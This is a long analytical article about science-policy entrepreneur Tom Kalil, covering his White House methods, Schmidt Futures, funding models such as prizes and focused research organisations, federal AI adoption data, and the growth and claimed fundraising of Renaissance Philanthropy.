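# Tom Kalil and Renaissance Philanthropy: science funding and AI initiatives

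## How Kalil worked in the White House, 1993–2017

Thomas Kalil is an American specialist in science and technology policy. He worked in the White House for sixteen years, under Presidents Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, and since May 2024 he has been chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs science funds for wealthy donors. In government he contributed to federal programmes on nanotechnology, neuroscience, robotics and the early internet. He is at least as well known for how he got such programmes started, because he has spent years explaining his methods. He calls the role "policy entrepreneur", meaning someone inside or outside government who develops a policy idea and persuades those in authority to act on it. Linda Hill and Allison Wigen wrote a Harvard case study about his time in that role, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*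 sets out the techniques for donors.

Kalil described the method in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (2017). He discussed it at length in Wiblin and Harris's *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (2019), an interview for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as they can.

### Two presidents and two offices

Kalil traces his career to the summer of 1987, when he volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign. He picked Dukakis mainly because both he and the campaign were in the Boston area. Few others were competing for the work so early in the race, and he knew something about international trade, on which the candidates disagreed. In the campaign's issues department, he learned how to study an unfamiliar subject quickly and work out what a candidate needed to know about it. Dukakis lost, but several of Kalil's colleagues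 went on to work for Bill Clinton. In autumn 1992 they brought Kalil to Little Rock to write position papers, and after the election they recommended him to Robert Rubin, the investment banker whom Clinton had chosen to run a new National Economic Council (NEC).

Kalil, still in his late twenties, took the technology portfolio on a staff of 20 to 30. In 1993 he saw Mosaic, an early web browser, running over the fast connection at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and went round the White House showing colleagues what was coming. He told Wiblin and Harris that this helped him years later when he argued that nanotechnology mattered, because people remembered that he had been right about the internet.

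Kalil spent the George W. Bush years at the University of California, Berkeley, then ran Obama's transition team for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates federal science policy. He stayed for all eight years as a deputy to its director, John Holdren. He was also a senior adviser at the National Economic Council, according to The Hamilton Project's *Thomas Kalil*. By his count, OSTP grew from about 40 people to more than 100, and about 20 of them worked for him at any one time.

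### What OSTP can and cannot order

OSTP can call agencies together, comment on their budgets and draft papers for the president to sign, but it cannot move money between agencies or instruct one to open a research programme. The interviewer in Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office* describes its power as mainly advisory.

The political scientist David Hart assessed Clinton's first term in *Managing Technology Policy at the White House* and found the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) "structurally weak". It had influence when it had powerful allies or knew something nobody else did. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) held the real power over research budgets and decided how far OSTP could take part in its reviews. Clinton had also created a cabinet-level science council for OSTP to run, but the full council met once, and he attended for half an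 hour.

Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that some agencies took presidential orders seriously while others did as little as they could get away with, sometimes because they lacked the staff and sometimes because they had never liked the idea. Late in an administration, an agency could fairly say that it had more orders than it could carry out. Kalil came to think of announcing a policy as about a third of the work.

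In Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur (with Tom Kalil)* (2023), Kalil listed five tools available to the executive branch. The president can work with Congress on a law, as Obama's staff did to let every agency offer incentive prizes. He can also propose funding in his budget, which Congress must then approve. Departments can act under existing laws. When immigration legislation stalled, a member of Kalil's team worked with the Department of Homeland Security on a rule that opened a route into the country for foreign entrepreneurs. The president can also bring people together, which matters most where nobody is in charge. Obama wanted more high schools to teach computer science, but the United States has about 15,000 school districts and no national curriculum, so the White House had to build a coalition of governors, companies and foundations. Finally, the president can hire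 people, as Obama did after the failed launch of the health insurance website healthcare.gov, when he created the US Digital Service to bring software engineers and designers into government.

### Getting a yes from people who report to someone else

Under Clinton, Kalil had a desk, a phone and a White House business card, but almost nobody reported to him. He calls what he learned there "influence without authority". One advantage over a normal management job was that he could take up whatever interested him, while an official with a budget and a defined responsibility gets strange looks for holding opinions on someone else's programme.

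Most of Kalil's method follows from the observation that busy people do not want another task. When he needed Holdren to win over a cabinet secretary, he asked whether Holdren would send an email if Kalil drafted it, and Holdren generally agreed. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*, Kalil described giving similar advice to Berkeley students whose letter to the chancellor had gone unanswered for a month. He told them to write the reply they hoped to receive and send it to the person who would edit it for the chancellor's signature. If an agency had no expert on a subject and no money to hire one, he told Statecraft, his team would offer to find someone for free, provided the agency supplied a desk and a phone.

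Kalil's team kept its mottos on a whiteboard belonging to Kumar Garg, his deputy and now president of Renaissance Philanthropy. One was "Talk to who owns the paper," meaning whoever has the draft open on a computer, because government decisions take effect through documents. Colleagues used to ask Kalil how he had got a line into the State of the Union address. He had asked the speechwriter. He admits this sounds trivial, but the hard part was already having a relationship with the speechwriter.

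Another motto was "the schedule is your friend". Once the president had agreed to appear at an event in two weeks, Kalil could tell everyone involved that their part had to be ready by then. He used the weeks before such events to ask companies, universities and foundations what they would commit to doing. Afterwards someone had to follow up, because an agency that hears from the White House only once may conclude that the subject is not a priority.

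Kalil ranks hiring above all of this. He looked for people who arrived with a project they already cared about. Maya Shankar, a young neuroscientist, wanted the government to create a unit like Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. She started with no budget, recruited 20 behavioural scientists, set up 60 projects with agencies and got Obama to sign an order making the unit permanent. Not every appointment worked out, but many lasted only a year unless Kalil renewed them, which limited the damage from a bad hire. He also relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and local governments for up to four years.

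The team's rule was to give away credit whenever claiming it would slow things down. If an agency head badly wanted to introduce the president at an event, the team let them. Kalil was content if a few of the right people knew who had done the work.

### The magic laptop and "policy readiness"

Visitors to Kalil's office often told him that their subject was important. When he agreed and asked what they wanted him to do, they said he should "make it a priority". Many could not be more specific, so he began asking them to imagine that the president had offered to telephone anyone on the planet for them. They then had to say whom the president should call and what he should ask that person to do.

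In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment* (2022), a post for the Federation of American Scientists, Kalil gives a version for people who will never be in the Oval Office. He imagines a laptop that makes any press release typed on it come true. The writer must supply a headline stating the goal, then a paragraph on each participant in the form "organisation A takes action B to achieve goal C". Each organisation must plausibly be willing and able to do its part, so a company cannot act flatly against its shareholders' interests. The writer then has to answer harder questions about why each member would find it worthwhile to join, who should ask them, whether another member can remove the obstacle if someone is willing but unable, and what evidence there is that B would lead to C.

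In the mid-1990s, John Gage of Sun Microsystems proposed NetDay, a day when volunteers would wire California's schools to the internet, and mocked up a web page showing how it would look. Kalil passed the page to Vice President Al Gore. Gore took it for a finished plan and told Clinton, who decided to announce it. Kalil and Gage had a week to persuade chief executives to endorse an event that did not yet exist. Gage then built an online map where people could volunteer at any of 12,000 schools, and tens of thousands signed up. Kalil describes the episode as a self-fulfilling prophecy. It was also a big risk to the president's credibility, and Kalil remembers being very nervous.

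The laptop tests whether an idea is specific, but not whether it is good. Kalil took up that второй question in July 2024 in *Increasing the “Policy Readiness” of Ideas*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. NASA and the Defense Department rate how close a technology is to use, and Kalil proposes assessing policy ideas in a similar way, with twelve questions. The early ones cover the problem, its root cause, the case for government involvement, and lessons from past attempts and other countries. Later ones ask which measures of progress people could game, what the options would cost, which documents someone has to draft, who objects and why, and whether the responsible agency could carry the policy out. There are no levels or scores, so the questions work as a checklist. Kalil concedes in the laptop post that someone with a strong sense that the world can be changed may push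 a solution without good evidence that it works, and the checklist guards against this.

### Adding money to the Ebola request

The best-documented small example of Kalil's method dates from the 2014 Ebola epidemic. He was not working mainly on infectious disease, but a DARPA programme manager named Dan Wattendorf had earlier briefed him on a plan to cut the time between identifying a new pathogen and having a treatment from years to months. Wattendorf wanted to identify the antibodies that protect survivors of an infection, then make a synthetic strand of genetic material that encodes them, so that a patient's own body could produce them. This would take much less time than developing a conventional vaccine.

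When the epidemic came, Kalil knew that the president would send Congress an emergency supplemental, a request for money outside the normal budget. He called Wattendorf to ask whether DARPA could use more funding for this work, and Wattendorf and the agency's leaders said yes. Kalil then went to OMB, which controlled the request. According to his account on Hear This Idea, OMB officials told him on a Friday afternoon that they had circulated the idea and everyone opposed it, but that they would include it if he could get everyone to agree by Monday. He and Wattendorf called the objecting agencies, which referred them to more technical staff. Those staff agreed, and the money went into the request.

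Ebola was only part of Kalil's motive. He thought the technique, if it worked, would almost certainly help with later epidemics and perhaps with engineered pathogens, and the crisis gave him a chance to fund it. He adds that Wattendorf was also the manager who paid Moderna to work on infectious disease, when the company would otherwise have concentrated on cancer. That is a point in favour of DARPA's willingness to back unpopular ideas, but it is little evidence of what the weekend of phone calls achieved. Kalil does not claim that the supplemental paid for Moderna's work, and neither of his accounts gives the size of the addition or its results.

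### Steering DARPA towards AI safety or engineered pathogens

Kalil worked through a second, hypothetical case for Wiblin and Harris, in which someone wants the government to fund more research on AI safety or on defences against engineered pathogens. He starts by asking which agency could do the work and how it decides what to fund, rather than by lobbying for a bigger budget.

In 2019 he put DARPA's budget at $3.5 billion (by 2023 he was quoting slightly under $4 billion) and said that its projects end after four years. If they end at an even rate, a quarter of the $3.5 billion, or about $875 million, becomes available each year without any new money from Congress. The director does not necessarily choose how to spend it. Candidates for programme manager arrive with a proposal and defend it against the Heilmeier Catechism, a former director's set of questions for judging research programmes.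 The way to influence DARPA is therefore to find a first-rate scientist who has a convincing proposal and will move to Washington for about four years. The $875 million is an upper limit, and all the other candidates are competing for the same money.

This does not work at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across the sciences. NSF also borrows its leaders from universities. Kalil mentions that a visiting professor runs its computer science division, which has a budget of a billion dollars. But NSF will not stop funding condensed matter physics one year to make room for something else, so anyone who wants a new programme generally has to find new money for it.

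Kalil also suggested that a critical mass of AI researchers could make a real difference by asking the government to double its spending on AI safety and specifying the research directions and the cost, as long as someone inside government took up the cause. The researchers would not have to be unanimous, but their request would have to avoid a serious clash with other values and cost less than tens of billions of dollars.

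### Existential risk and the long term

Much of the 2019 interview concerns existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves far more weight than it gets. Kalil found the ideas attractive but doubted they would gain much support in Washington. Science officials are used to investments that pay off in 20 years, but he said that policymakers who struggle to predict the effects of their actions over several years are very modest about their ability to do so over a century.

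Kalil had three suggestions. The first was to use a crisis, as with Ebola. The second was to find an agency whose mission already covers the risk. When Kalil learned how little NASA spent on dangerous asteroids, he worked to get the agency to do more with its deputy administrator, Lori Garver, who shared his interest. The third was to look for a first step. Building an industrial economy in space might take generations, but work can begin now on mapping the Moon's ice, which could become rocket fuel.

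Kalil also considered how to frame risks for officials. He would argue for defences against engineered pathogens by starting with Ebola, Zika and bird flu, which officials know will recur, and choosing measures that help against both natural and engineered outbreaks. On AI, he thought it better to start with existing algorithms than with self-improving machines. To warn against chasing any single measure, he cited the National Health Service, where a target for shorter waiting times led to ambulances driving patients around for longer.

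He disagreed with his hosts about priorities. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, often rank causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Kalil called it "false exactitude" to score one problem 30 and another 27. He thought efforts on climate change, antibiotic resistance and Alzheimer's disease all fell far short of what was needed, and he would rather bring many more people into hard problems than redistribute the few already working on them. He advised anyone who wanted a public movement for the long term to start with likely disasters and move on to unlikely ones later. This is sensible politics, but it does not really answer the case for neglected risks. Governments have been underperforming on climate change for decades, so work on other risks may be delayed for a very long time if it has to come after climate change.

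### How good is the evidence?

Almost all of these stories come from Kalil, and most of them end well. Hart offers an outside check on the first few years. He concluded that the NEC influenced technology policy mainly through the sustained interest of a few staff members, whom he too called policy entrepreneurs. He does not name them, but technology was Kalil's portfolio. Hart also noted that they could draw on contacts in Congress and the clout of their superiors, among other resources, so their influence without authority depended to a fair extent on other people's authority. The small staff also limited what they could do, and the NEC's lack of analysts became a serious constraint as the administration ran out of ideas inherited from Congress.

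Hart proposed, among other remedies, that OSTP's technology chief hold a second post at the NEC and that the office bring in young researchers for a year or two at a time. A decade later, under Obama, Kalil held both posts and had a team full of short-term recruits, so it is hard to say how much of the later success came from the techniques and how much from a better-placed, better-staffed office. Hart himself worked at OSTP in 2011 and 2012, according to George Mason University's *David M. Hart*.

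The two research programmes most often cited in Kalil's favour are difficult to evaluate. He helped persuade Clinton to launch the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which funds research on materials so small that they take on new properties. His part was largely to put the science in plain terms. When scientists talked about storage densities, he talked about fitting the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube. He put the resulting investment at $23 billion in 2019 and $38 billion in 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tom Kalil* page gives $40 billion. These figures measure spending, and they overstate what the initiative added, because Clinton committed to doubling federal funding, so roughly half of the enlarged budget already existed. Kalil told Hear This Idea that he would do some things differently, but he judged the investment worthwhile, citing a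 study that put revenue from nanotechnology-enabled products at $67 billion to $83 billion in 2022. Revenue is a weak test, because it includes the value of everything else in a product and doesn't show what companies would have developed anyway.

The BRAIN Initiative, which pays for tools to record and map brain activity, began with a group of neuroscientists who approached Kalil in 2011 and 2012. He asked other researchers whether the time was right, then won the support of the heads of NIH (the National Institutes of Health), NSF and DARPA, none of whom he could compel. It started as a $300 million public-private effort, and in 2015 Kalil hoped it would guide more than $4 billion over 12 years (Getting Smart, *Driving Innovation from the White House*, 2015). Congress funded the NIH part for ten years, although it normally commits funding one year at a time. That is a striking result for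 a coalition-builder, though it doesn't show whether the tools have transformed neuroscience.

Kalil's record also depends on which issues he chose to work on. He acknowledges that nanotechnology was easy in one respect, because in 1999 hardly anyone outside the science agencies had heard of it and nobody was organised against it. He contrasts it with the 1996 Telecommunications Act, where conflict within the industry left little room for new ideas. He mentions a few failures, notably an attempt to win back the market for flat-panel displays from Japan and Korea, but he never says how many proposals he took up and lost, so his success rate can't be calculated.

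It is also unclear how well the method works for people outside the White House. Kalil told Clearer Thinking that outsiders can do a great deal but need a partner inside. The most encouraging case is Jennifer Erickson, who worked on organ transplants on his team and continued that work after leaving. With Greg Segal, who runs the nonprofit Organize, she campaigned against the monopoly contract for managing the national transplant network, using data on more than 28,000 organs that went unrecovered each year. Congress eventually passed a bipartisan law that opened the contract to competition. However, this account comes from Renaissance Philanthropy, and Erickson, though no longer in the White House, knew it from working there.

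## Schmidt Futures and his views on government capacity, from 2017

Kalil left the White House with Obama in 2017 and became chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Much of its work was finding able people and backing them early. It supported 15- to 17-year-olds through Rise, new PhDs moving into a second discipline through the Schmidt Science Fellows, and people in mid-career through the Innovation Fellows. Kalil told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that he saw more value in asking good people what they were trying to solve than in picking a problem, a region and a theory of change and then talking only to people who fit. He thought this was particularly true when people had an idea but little evidence yet that it would work.

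### Focused research organisations

One of the Innovation Fellows was Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at DeepMind. He and a colleague, Sam Rodriques, had noticed scientific projects where the next step was clear but nobody was in a position to take it. Some would produce a public good, such as a huge free dataset, and so offered investors no return. Universities were a poor fit because graduate students and postdocs get ahead by being first author on a paper, which makes it hard to keep 20 of them working on one shared product. Centre grants, the usual funding for mid-sized projects, have a similar weakness. Kalil told Hear This Idea that such a grant often covers 20 senior researchers at three universities, each of whom "feels morally entitled to 5% of the budget".

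A focused research organisation is a nonprofit with its own chief executive and staff, set up to clear one such obstacle. Kalil had in mind a budget of around $50 million. He encouraged Marblestone to write the idea up, and took it more seriously when Marblestone offered to leave DeepMind and spend ten years on it. Schmidt Futures gave Marblestone a fellowship, and the two men spent a year asking more than 100 scientists and engineers whether such an organisation could remove a bottleneck in their field. The Schmidts then agreed to fund two. Marblestone went on to run Convergent Research, which creates more of these organisations, and Kalil was its chair by December 2024.

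Kalil says this is "certainly not the right model for most projects". It appeals to him partly because researchers don't bother to design projects that nobody would fund, but may start to once a funder exists. He cites a survey by Fast Grants, an emergency research fund from the pandemic, which asked its biomedical grantees whether they would change their research if they could spend their existing money as they liked. By his recollection, 78% said they would change it a lot. That result is awkward for the agencies that fund these researchers, though it doesn't show that their preferred work would have been better.

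### Agencies without research budgets

Kalil sees a similar gap across government. He told Wiblin and Harris that the United States takes science seriously for defence, energy, space, health and basic research, but that the agencies responsible for many other problems have little or no capacity to invest in it. His favourite example is the Department of Labor, whose research budget he put at $0 in 2023. People at DARPA could ask what it would take to fly from New York to Los Angeles in 11 minutes and 20 seconds, but nobody at the Department of Labor had the money or the mandate to ask that sort of question about job training, even though Kalil said that some of the largest federal training programmes left people worse off than if they hadn't enrolled. He would like such an agency to have a chief scientist who could set a target like raising the pay of workers without degrees by $20,000 in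 under six months.

Someone must have evaluated those training programmes to know that they fail, so the $0 is best read as the lack of a budget for developing better ones.

A donor can fund work that no agency has a mandate to do and back an idea before there is enough evidence to satisfy a review panel. Kalil doesn't think this replaces government, which is slower but works on a scale he couldn't imagine reaching from anywhere else. When asked on Hear This Idea whether a more effective government would leave philanthropists with nothing to do, he called that a "high-class problem" and an unlikely one. He expects American taxpayers to keep spending little on research into other countries' problems, such as how farming in sub-Saharan Africa can cope with climate change.

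A foundation could pay for a better way of training workers, but the Department of Labor or its partners would still have to run it. Kalil partly acknowledges this difficulty when he says that policymakers give too little thought to whether an agency can carry out their decisions, because they tend to come from law, economics, think tanks and campaigns and have rarely managed operations.

### Paying for results

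Kalil became interested in prizes in the late 1990s, when he came across *Longitude*, a book about the British Parliament's reward for a way to measure longitude at sea. He helped DARPA get the legal authority to offer prizes, which it used for a series of self-driving car competitions. A team led by Sebastian Thrun won the second one. By Kalil's account, Google co-founder Larry Page was at the finish line and promptly acquired the team, which is how the driverless car company Waymo began. Under Obama, Kalil worked with the Senate on the law that lets every agency offer prizes of up to $50 million, and by 2023 agencies had used prizes well over 1,000 times. That number doesn't show how many of the prizes produced anything useful, and Kalil concedes that the right inventor sometimes never hears about a prize.

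Kalil calls a prize a kind of "conditional commitment", a promise to pay only if something works. He likes to point out that the government already does the reverse through loan guarantees, which promise trillions of dollars to cover debts if borrowers fail. The comparison gets officials' attention, though it is a little unfair because a guarantee is meant to help a project get the money it needs to succeed.

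Kalil's model for paying on success is NASA's agreement with SpaceX. Without the Space Shuttle, the United States had to pay Russia more than $50 million to send each astronaut to the International Space Station. NASA promised SpaceX that it would buy flights on a rocket that could carry cargo, and eventually crew, to the station, and would pay for intermediate milestones. SpaceX could show those promises to investors. NASA got the use of the Falcon 9 rocket for what Kalil describes as a fraction of the traditional cost.

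Market shaping extends the idea to products that companies have no commercial reason to develop. Drug companies neglect vaccines for diseases of the poor because the patients have no money. The economist Michael Kremer and others came up with the advance market commitment, in effect a purchase order for a product that doesn't exist yet. Five countries and the Gates Foundation made such a commitment to GSK and Pfizer, promising to contribute a fixed amount per dose, for a set number of doses, if the companies developed a safe and effective vaccine. This shifted the risk of finding no buyers to the sponsors, though the companies still bore the risk that the vaccine wouldn't work. Kalil wants similar incentives for new antibiotics, which investors tell him are a terrible market.

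He named several obstacles. Congress often tells agencies to spend their money within two years, which suits a grant but not a promise to pay that may come due in ten years or never. Few people know how to design these schemes, and a badly chosen target encourages people to game it. For example, he said, teachers may focus on the pupils just below the pass mark when schools are judged on test scores.

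*Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation* is a Pioneering Spirit blog post about the Hear This Idea interview. Its unnamed reviewer supports paying for outcomes but wanted to hear more about the difficulty of measuring them. A decade earlier, many people had been excited about social impact bonds, in which investors pay for a social programme and the government repays them if the programme meets its targets. But it proved hard to find measures that were unambiguous and kept tracking what people cared about. The reviewer suggests learning from credit-rating agencies, which combine numbers with structured judgement.

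The objection matters most for the problems that Kalil says the government neglects. The government can easily tell whether a rocket has reached the space station. It is much harder to tell whether it should pay for a trainee's wages, because those depend on who enrolled and on the local economy.

### Temporary staff and the case for optimism

Kalil argues for bringing in technical people for short periods mainly by pointing to the rescue of healthcare.gov, which led to the US Digital Service. He blamed the site's failure on the health department's inability to contract for website development. Engineers from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped what they were doing and worked 18-hour days to fix it.

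Kalil calls such a spell in government a "tour of duty". It widens the pool of recruits, since few leading engineers want to spend 40 years in the civil service. People who know when they are leaving (DARPA prints the date on their badges) are also less patient when told to wait until next year. He even sees an advantage in the loss of institutional memory, because nobody is left to object that the agency tried an idea in 1993 and it failed.

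In the December 2024 interview, the economist Matt Clancy asked Kalil for a bold case that the American government is effective, or at least underrated. Kalil didn't quite make one. He said there was plenty of room for improvement and that he would rather encourage people to get involved than listen to them complain. He had seen people in their twenties bring up-to-date software skills into agencies and make a difference, even as interns. With the country's 250th birthday approaching in 2026, he recalled that in the twentieth century it had defeated the Nazis, put astronauts on the Moon and sequenced the human genome, and he asked what similarly ambitious goals it should set next. Those achievements are a good reason to try, but they are weak evidence that today's agencies can do such things.

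Pioneering Spirit quotes a gloomier assessment from Jennifer Pahlka, who started Code for America, a nonprofit that works to improve government technology. She was writing about government suppliers in general, not Kalil's interview, and said they were not all that different from when she began in 2010. She thought the costs and results of Nava, a newer firm, should make it a strong choice across civilian agencies, but it had just over 500 people, while she put CGI Federal, an established contractor, at 90,000. Headcount is a crude measure, but it suggests that a decade of recruiting talented engineers into government had done little to change who builds most of its software.

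### AI in federal agencies

Kalil's comments on AI in government are mostly about science. In 2019 he gave AI safety as an example of research that DARPA might fund. In an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists in August 2022, he discussed how science agencies could use machine learning to speed up discovery.

He was more specific in February 2023, when he told Clearer Thinking that he had been asking researchers whether other fields could recreate the conditions behind AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had started with a well-defined problem, a public dataset that scientists had been building for decades and an agreed benchmark. Kalil thought that researchers tended to ask what data they could collect on an ordinary grant, and seldom what data would transform their field. In a December 2024 interview, he said that the government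 underfunds such shared resources. He said that if he led a science agency, he would ask researchers which datasets could matter as much as the one behind AlphaFold, and would not use centre grants to build them. He did not discuss in either interview whether agencies can test or oversee AI systems.

His general view that government capacity is very uneven is consistent with Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up from 710 in 2023, but five large agencies accounted for over half of them. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, while small agencies reported five. Just under 3% of the roughly 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills, although the share had risen to about 8% by 2024.

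These figures are rough because agencies compile their own lists and disagree about what counts. The Defense Department is exempt, and no agency has to report research uses, so the lists leave out much of what interests Kalil most. The divide also differs from the one he describes. The Justice Department is not known for its research budget, yet it reported 170 uses in law enforcement alone. For everyday uses of AI, an agency's size may matter more than a tradition of funding science.

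Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the information that agencies must provide about how they are managing the risks. Agencies also depended on suppliers. Contractors were involved in 72% of the systems in full use for which agencies said who the developer was. These findings fit Pahlka's complaint better than Kalil's optimism.

The staff cuts of 2025 may have worsened the shortage of expertise, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a Trump administration initiative that Elon Musk led for its first four months. About a quarter of the AI job advertisements dated from 2024 or later, so many recruits were still on probation and easy to dismiss when firings and resignations reduced the federal workforce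 by about 250,000. The administration also closed 18F, an in-house software team, and turned the US Digital Service, one of Kalil's models for temporary hiring, into DOGE's home. Employees who saw AI as a threat to their jobs had a reason to stall projects. But nobody has measured the damage to adoption, and it is unclear how many AI specialists left. Reported uses of AI still rose by 69% in 2025, partly because of clearer reporting rules.

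Brookings supports tours of duty but argues that they can't close the talent gap without investment in permanent staff. Career technologists keep knowledge and relationships in an agency after short-term staff leave. Without them, an official who dislikes a project can wait for the short-term staff to go, so the impatience Kalil values in those staff is of limited use unless someone who is staying also wants the project to succeed.

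### Staff paid for by donors

In the White House, Kalil had offered to find free experts for agencies. At Schmidt Futures, he worked for a donor who could help pay for them, which raised the question of what the donor might get in return.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the staff-loan law Kalil had used under Obama, lets outside organisations keep paying the people they lend to government. In 2019 he called the programme "very underappreciated", according to *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of Schmidt. For-profit companies can't sponsor staff under the law, and Schmidt Futures was a limited liability company. It instead gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, whose Day One Project had placed at least 24 fellows in government by the watchdog's count. Kalil and Garg, another Schmidt Futures executive, spoke at the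 project's launch, and its website carried Kalil's interview series.

The arrangement became a public dispute in March 2022, when Politico reported on Schmidt's links with OSTP. The following month, Republican lawmakers wrote to the White House counsel and the head of the Office of Government Ethics about it (House Science Committee Republicans, *Press Releases*). Senator Grassley (2023) described the conflict of interest in a letter to OSTP's director. Schmidt reportedly had large investments in technology, including AI and defence companies, while helping to fund the salaries of officials who worked on technology policy. Grassley requested the agreements covering these staff and asked how OSTP checked for conflicts. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that Congress should fund the government's own capacity to oversee AI, so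 that the government would not have to rely on outside groups with a stake in the outcome.

Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) that OSTP was "chronically underfunded" and that the government had for more than 25 years used pooled philanthropic money to help staff agencies. It said that it was one of 20 contributors to the fellowship fund, that a neutral party ran the fund, and that OSTP kept full control over appointments and policy. The Tech Transparency Project thinks this understates Schmidt Futures' role, and cites an article saying that it "led" the effort to establish the Day One Project.

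Neither Grassley nor the watchdog shows that a fellow changed a decision to suit Schmidt, or that Kalil chose who went where, and Grassley's letter doesn't mention Kalil. But Kalil has spent years explaining how much people can achieve in government without formal authority, and a donor who helps decide which subjects get extra staff has that kind of influence. If OSTP is as short of money as Schmidt Futures said, that strengthens Winters's case for paying these staff from public funds.

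## Renaissance Philanthropy since May 2024

Kalil launched Renaissance Philanthropy on 6 May 2024, with himself as chief executive and his longtime colleague Kumar Garg as president. Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave the founding donation. Kalil would not disclose the amount, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Can Fund a Tech Revolution* (2024). He stayed involved with two Schmidt-backed projects, Convergent Research and Future House, which is trying to build an AI scientist.

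The case for Renaissance Philanthropy began with how little very rich people give. The launch announcement, *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024), cites a 2018 study by the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits. The study found that nearly 2,000 American individuals and families worth more than $500 million gave away an average of 1.2% of their assets. Kalil and Garg think that many of them would give more to science if they had the time and expertise to choose projects, or an institution to do it for them. Garg told Inside Philanthropy (*How a New Philanthropy Advisory Firm Aims to Drive Science and Tech*, 2024) that the people surveyed had said they were too busy with their careers and families. That may be true, but people who preferred to keep their money would be unlikely to say so in a survey.

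### How a fund works

Renaissance Philanthropy's *The Fund Model* applies the structure of a venture capital fund to giving. In venture capital, pension funds and wealthy families (the "limited partners") provide the money, and a specialist (the "general partner") chooses the companies. Each philanthropic fund needs a thesis, a field strategist and an anchor donor, and planning can start with any of them. The thesis sets out measurable goals, a deadline, why philanthropy is well placed to reach the goals, and how the benefits will last after the fund closes. The field strategist, an expert with wide contacts, acts as the general partner and decides what to support. The anchor donor pays for the whole fund or enough of it to attract other donors. The fund spends its money over perhaps three to five years and then closes.

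Garg told ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider, an admirer of the organisation, in a June 2025 interview titled *Can donors save science?* that many rich people put off giving because they fear getting stuck. They may hire an adviser and want to change direction six months later, or make one grant to a researcher who then loses government funding and asks them to double it. If they give to a fund instead, they can meet the researchers and learn about the field, or lose interest for half a year, and the work continues. Garg said the model suits donors who want someone else to work out the strategy. He tells those who already know exactly what they want to pay for that a simpler arrangement would be better for them.

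Each fund also pays for its own staff and a share of the organisation's central costs. When Schneider asked about the management fee, Garg said it varied but gave no percentage.

Garg thinks the time limit makes it easier to judge results honestly. Foundations often keep a programme going for years while changing what it does, so nobody can say whether it worked. He once asked a donor to name the ten best programme officers in America, and the donor replied, "How would we even know that?" Someone who has run a fund with a stated goal and an end date would have a record to show their next employer.

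The comparison with venture capital is weakest when it comes to judging results. Investors eventually learn that a venture fund was bad because they get less money back. Donors get no money back even from a good fund, so someone has to decide whether it met its goals. If Renaissance Philanthropy does that itself, it will be evaluating its own work while trying to raise money for the next fund. Outside evaluators could solve part of the problem, but they would still have no common unit for comparing faster progress in mathematics with cheaper hydrogen.

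Tertiary Impact Capital is closer to ordinary finance than the other funds. It uses donors' money to guarantee loans for sustainable infrastructure, an idea Kalil has long found interesting in government. Donors lose money only if borrowers default, so they will learn whether the loans were sound, but not how much good the projects did.

### What the $533 million counts

In Renaissance Philanthropy's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Kalil and Garg wrote that the organisation had "catalyzed" more than $214 million and launched more than ten initiatives in its first year. A year later, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced that it had "mobilised" more than $533 million in two years and was running 22 programmes and funds. If it counted the same way both times, the second year accounted for about $319 million, about 50% more than the first.

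Only $268 million of the two-year total was for programmes that Renaissance Philanthropy manages. It says it "unlocked" the other $265 million for other organisations, but it didn't explain in the announcement what it had to do to count a gift. It might have designed a whole programme for a donor or just introduced the donor to a charity. The $268 million is therefore the better guide to its size, although it measures money raised, which could include pledges for future years, rather than money that has reached researchers.

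Neither number measures how much of this money donors would have given anyway, which matters because Kalil and Garg set out to increase giving. Many of the donors they name were already active. Garg's best example is the Walton Family Foundation, a long-standing funder of education. He said it had wanted to do more with technology but lacked technical experts to guide it, and that it became much more ambitious once Renaissance Philanthropy supplied them. This is plausibly extra giving, though the foundation might describe it differently.

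The Open Source for Science Fund, which supports the free software that scientists depend on, started in May 2026 with $20 million from Wellcome and Biohub, the biomedical research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026), its team previously ran a similar Chan Zuckerberg Initiative programme that spent $58 million on more than 230 software projects. The fund brings in other donors, but some of its money continues work that Zuckerberg and Chan were already supporting.

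There is little outside evidence to check these totals against. American charities normally file a public tax return each year, but Holdings' *Renaissance Philanthropy Fund*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, has no data from one. It lists revenue of $4.8 million and assets of $2.4 million under the organisation's correct tax number, but does not give the year. These figures are too uncertain to count against the $533 million, because they may cover only the organisation's first months and the revenue would not include money that donors paid directly to other groups.

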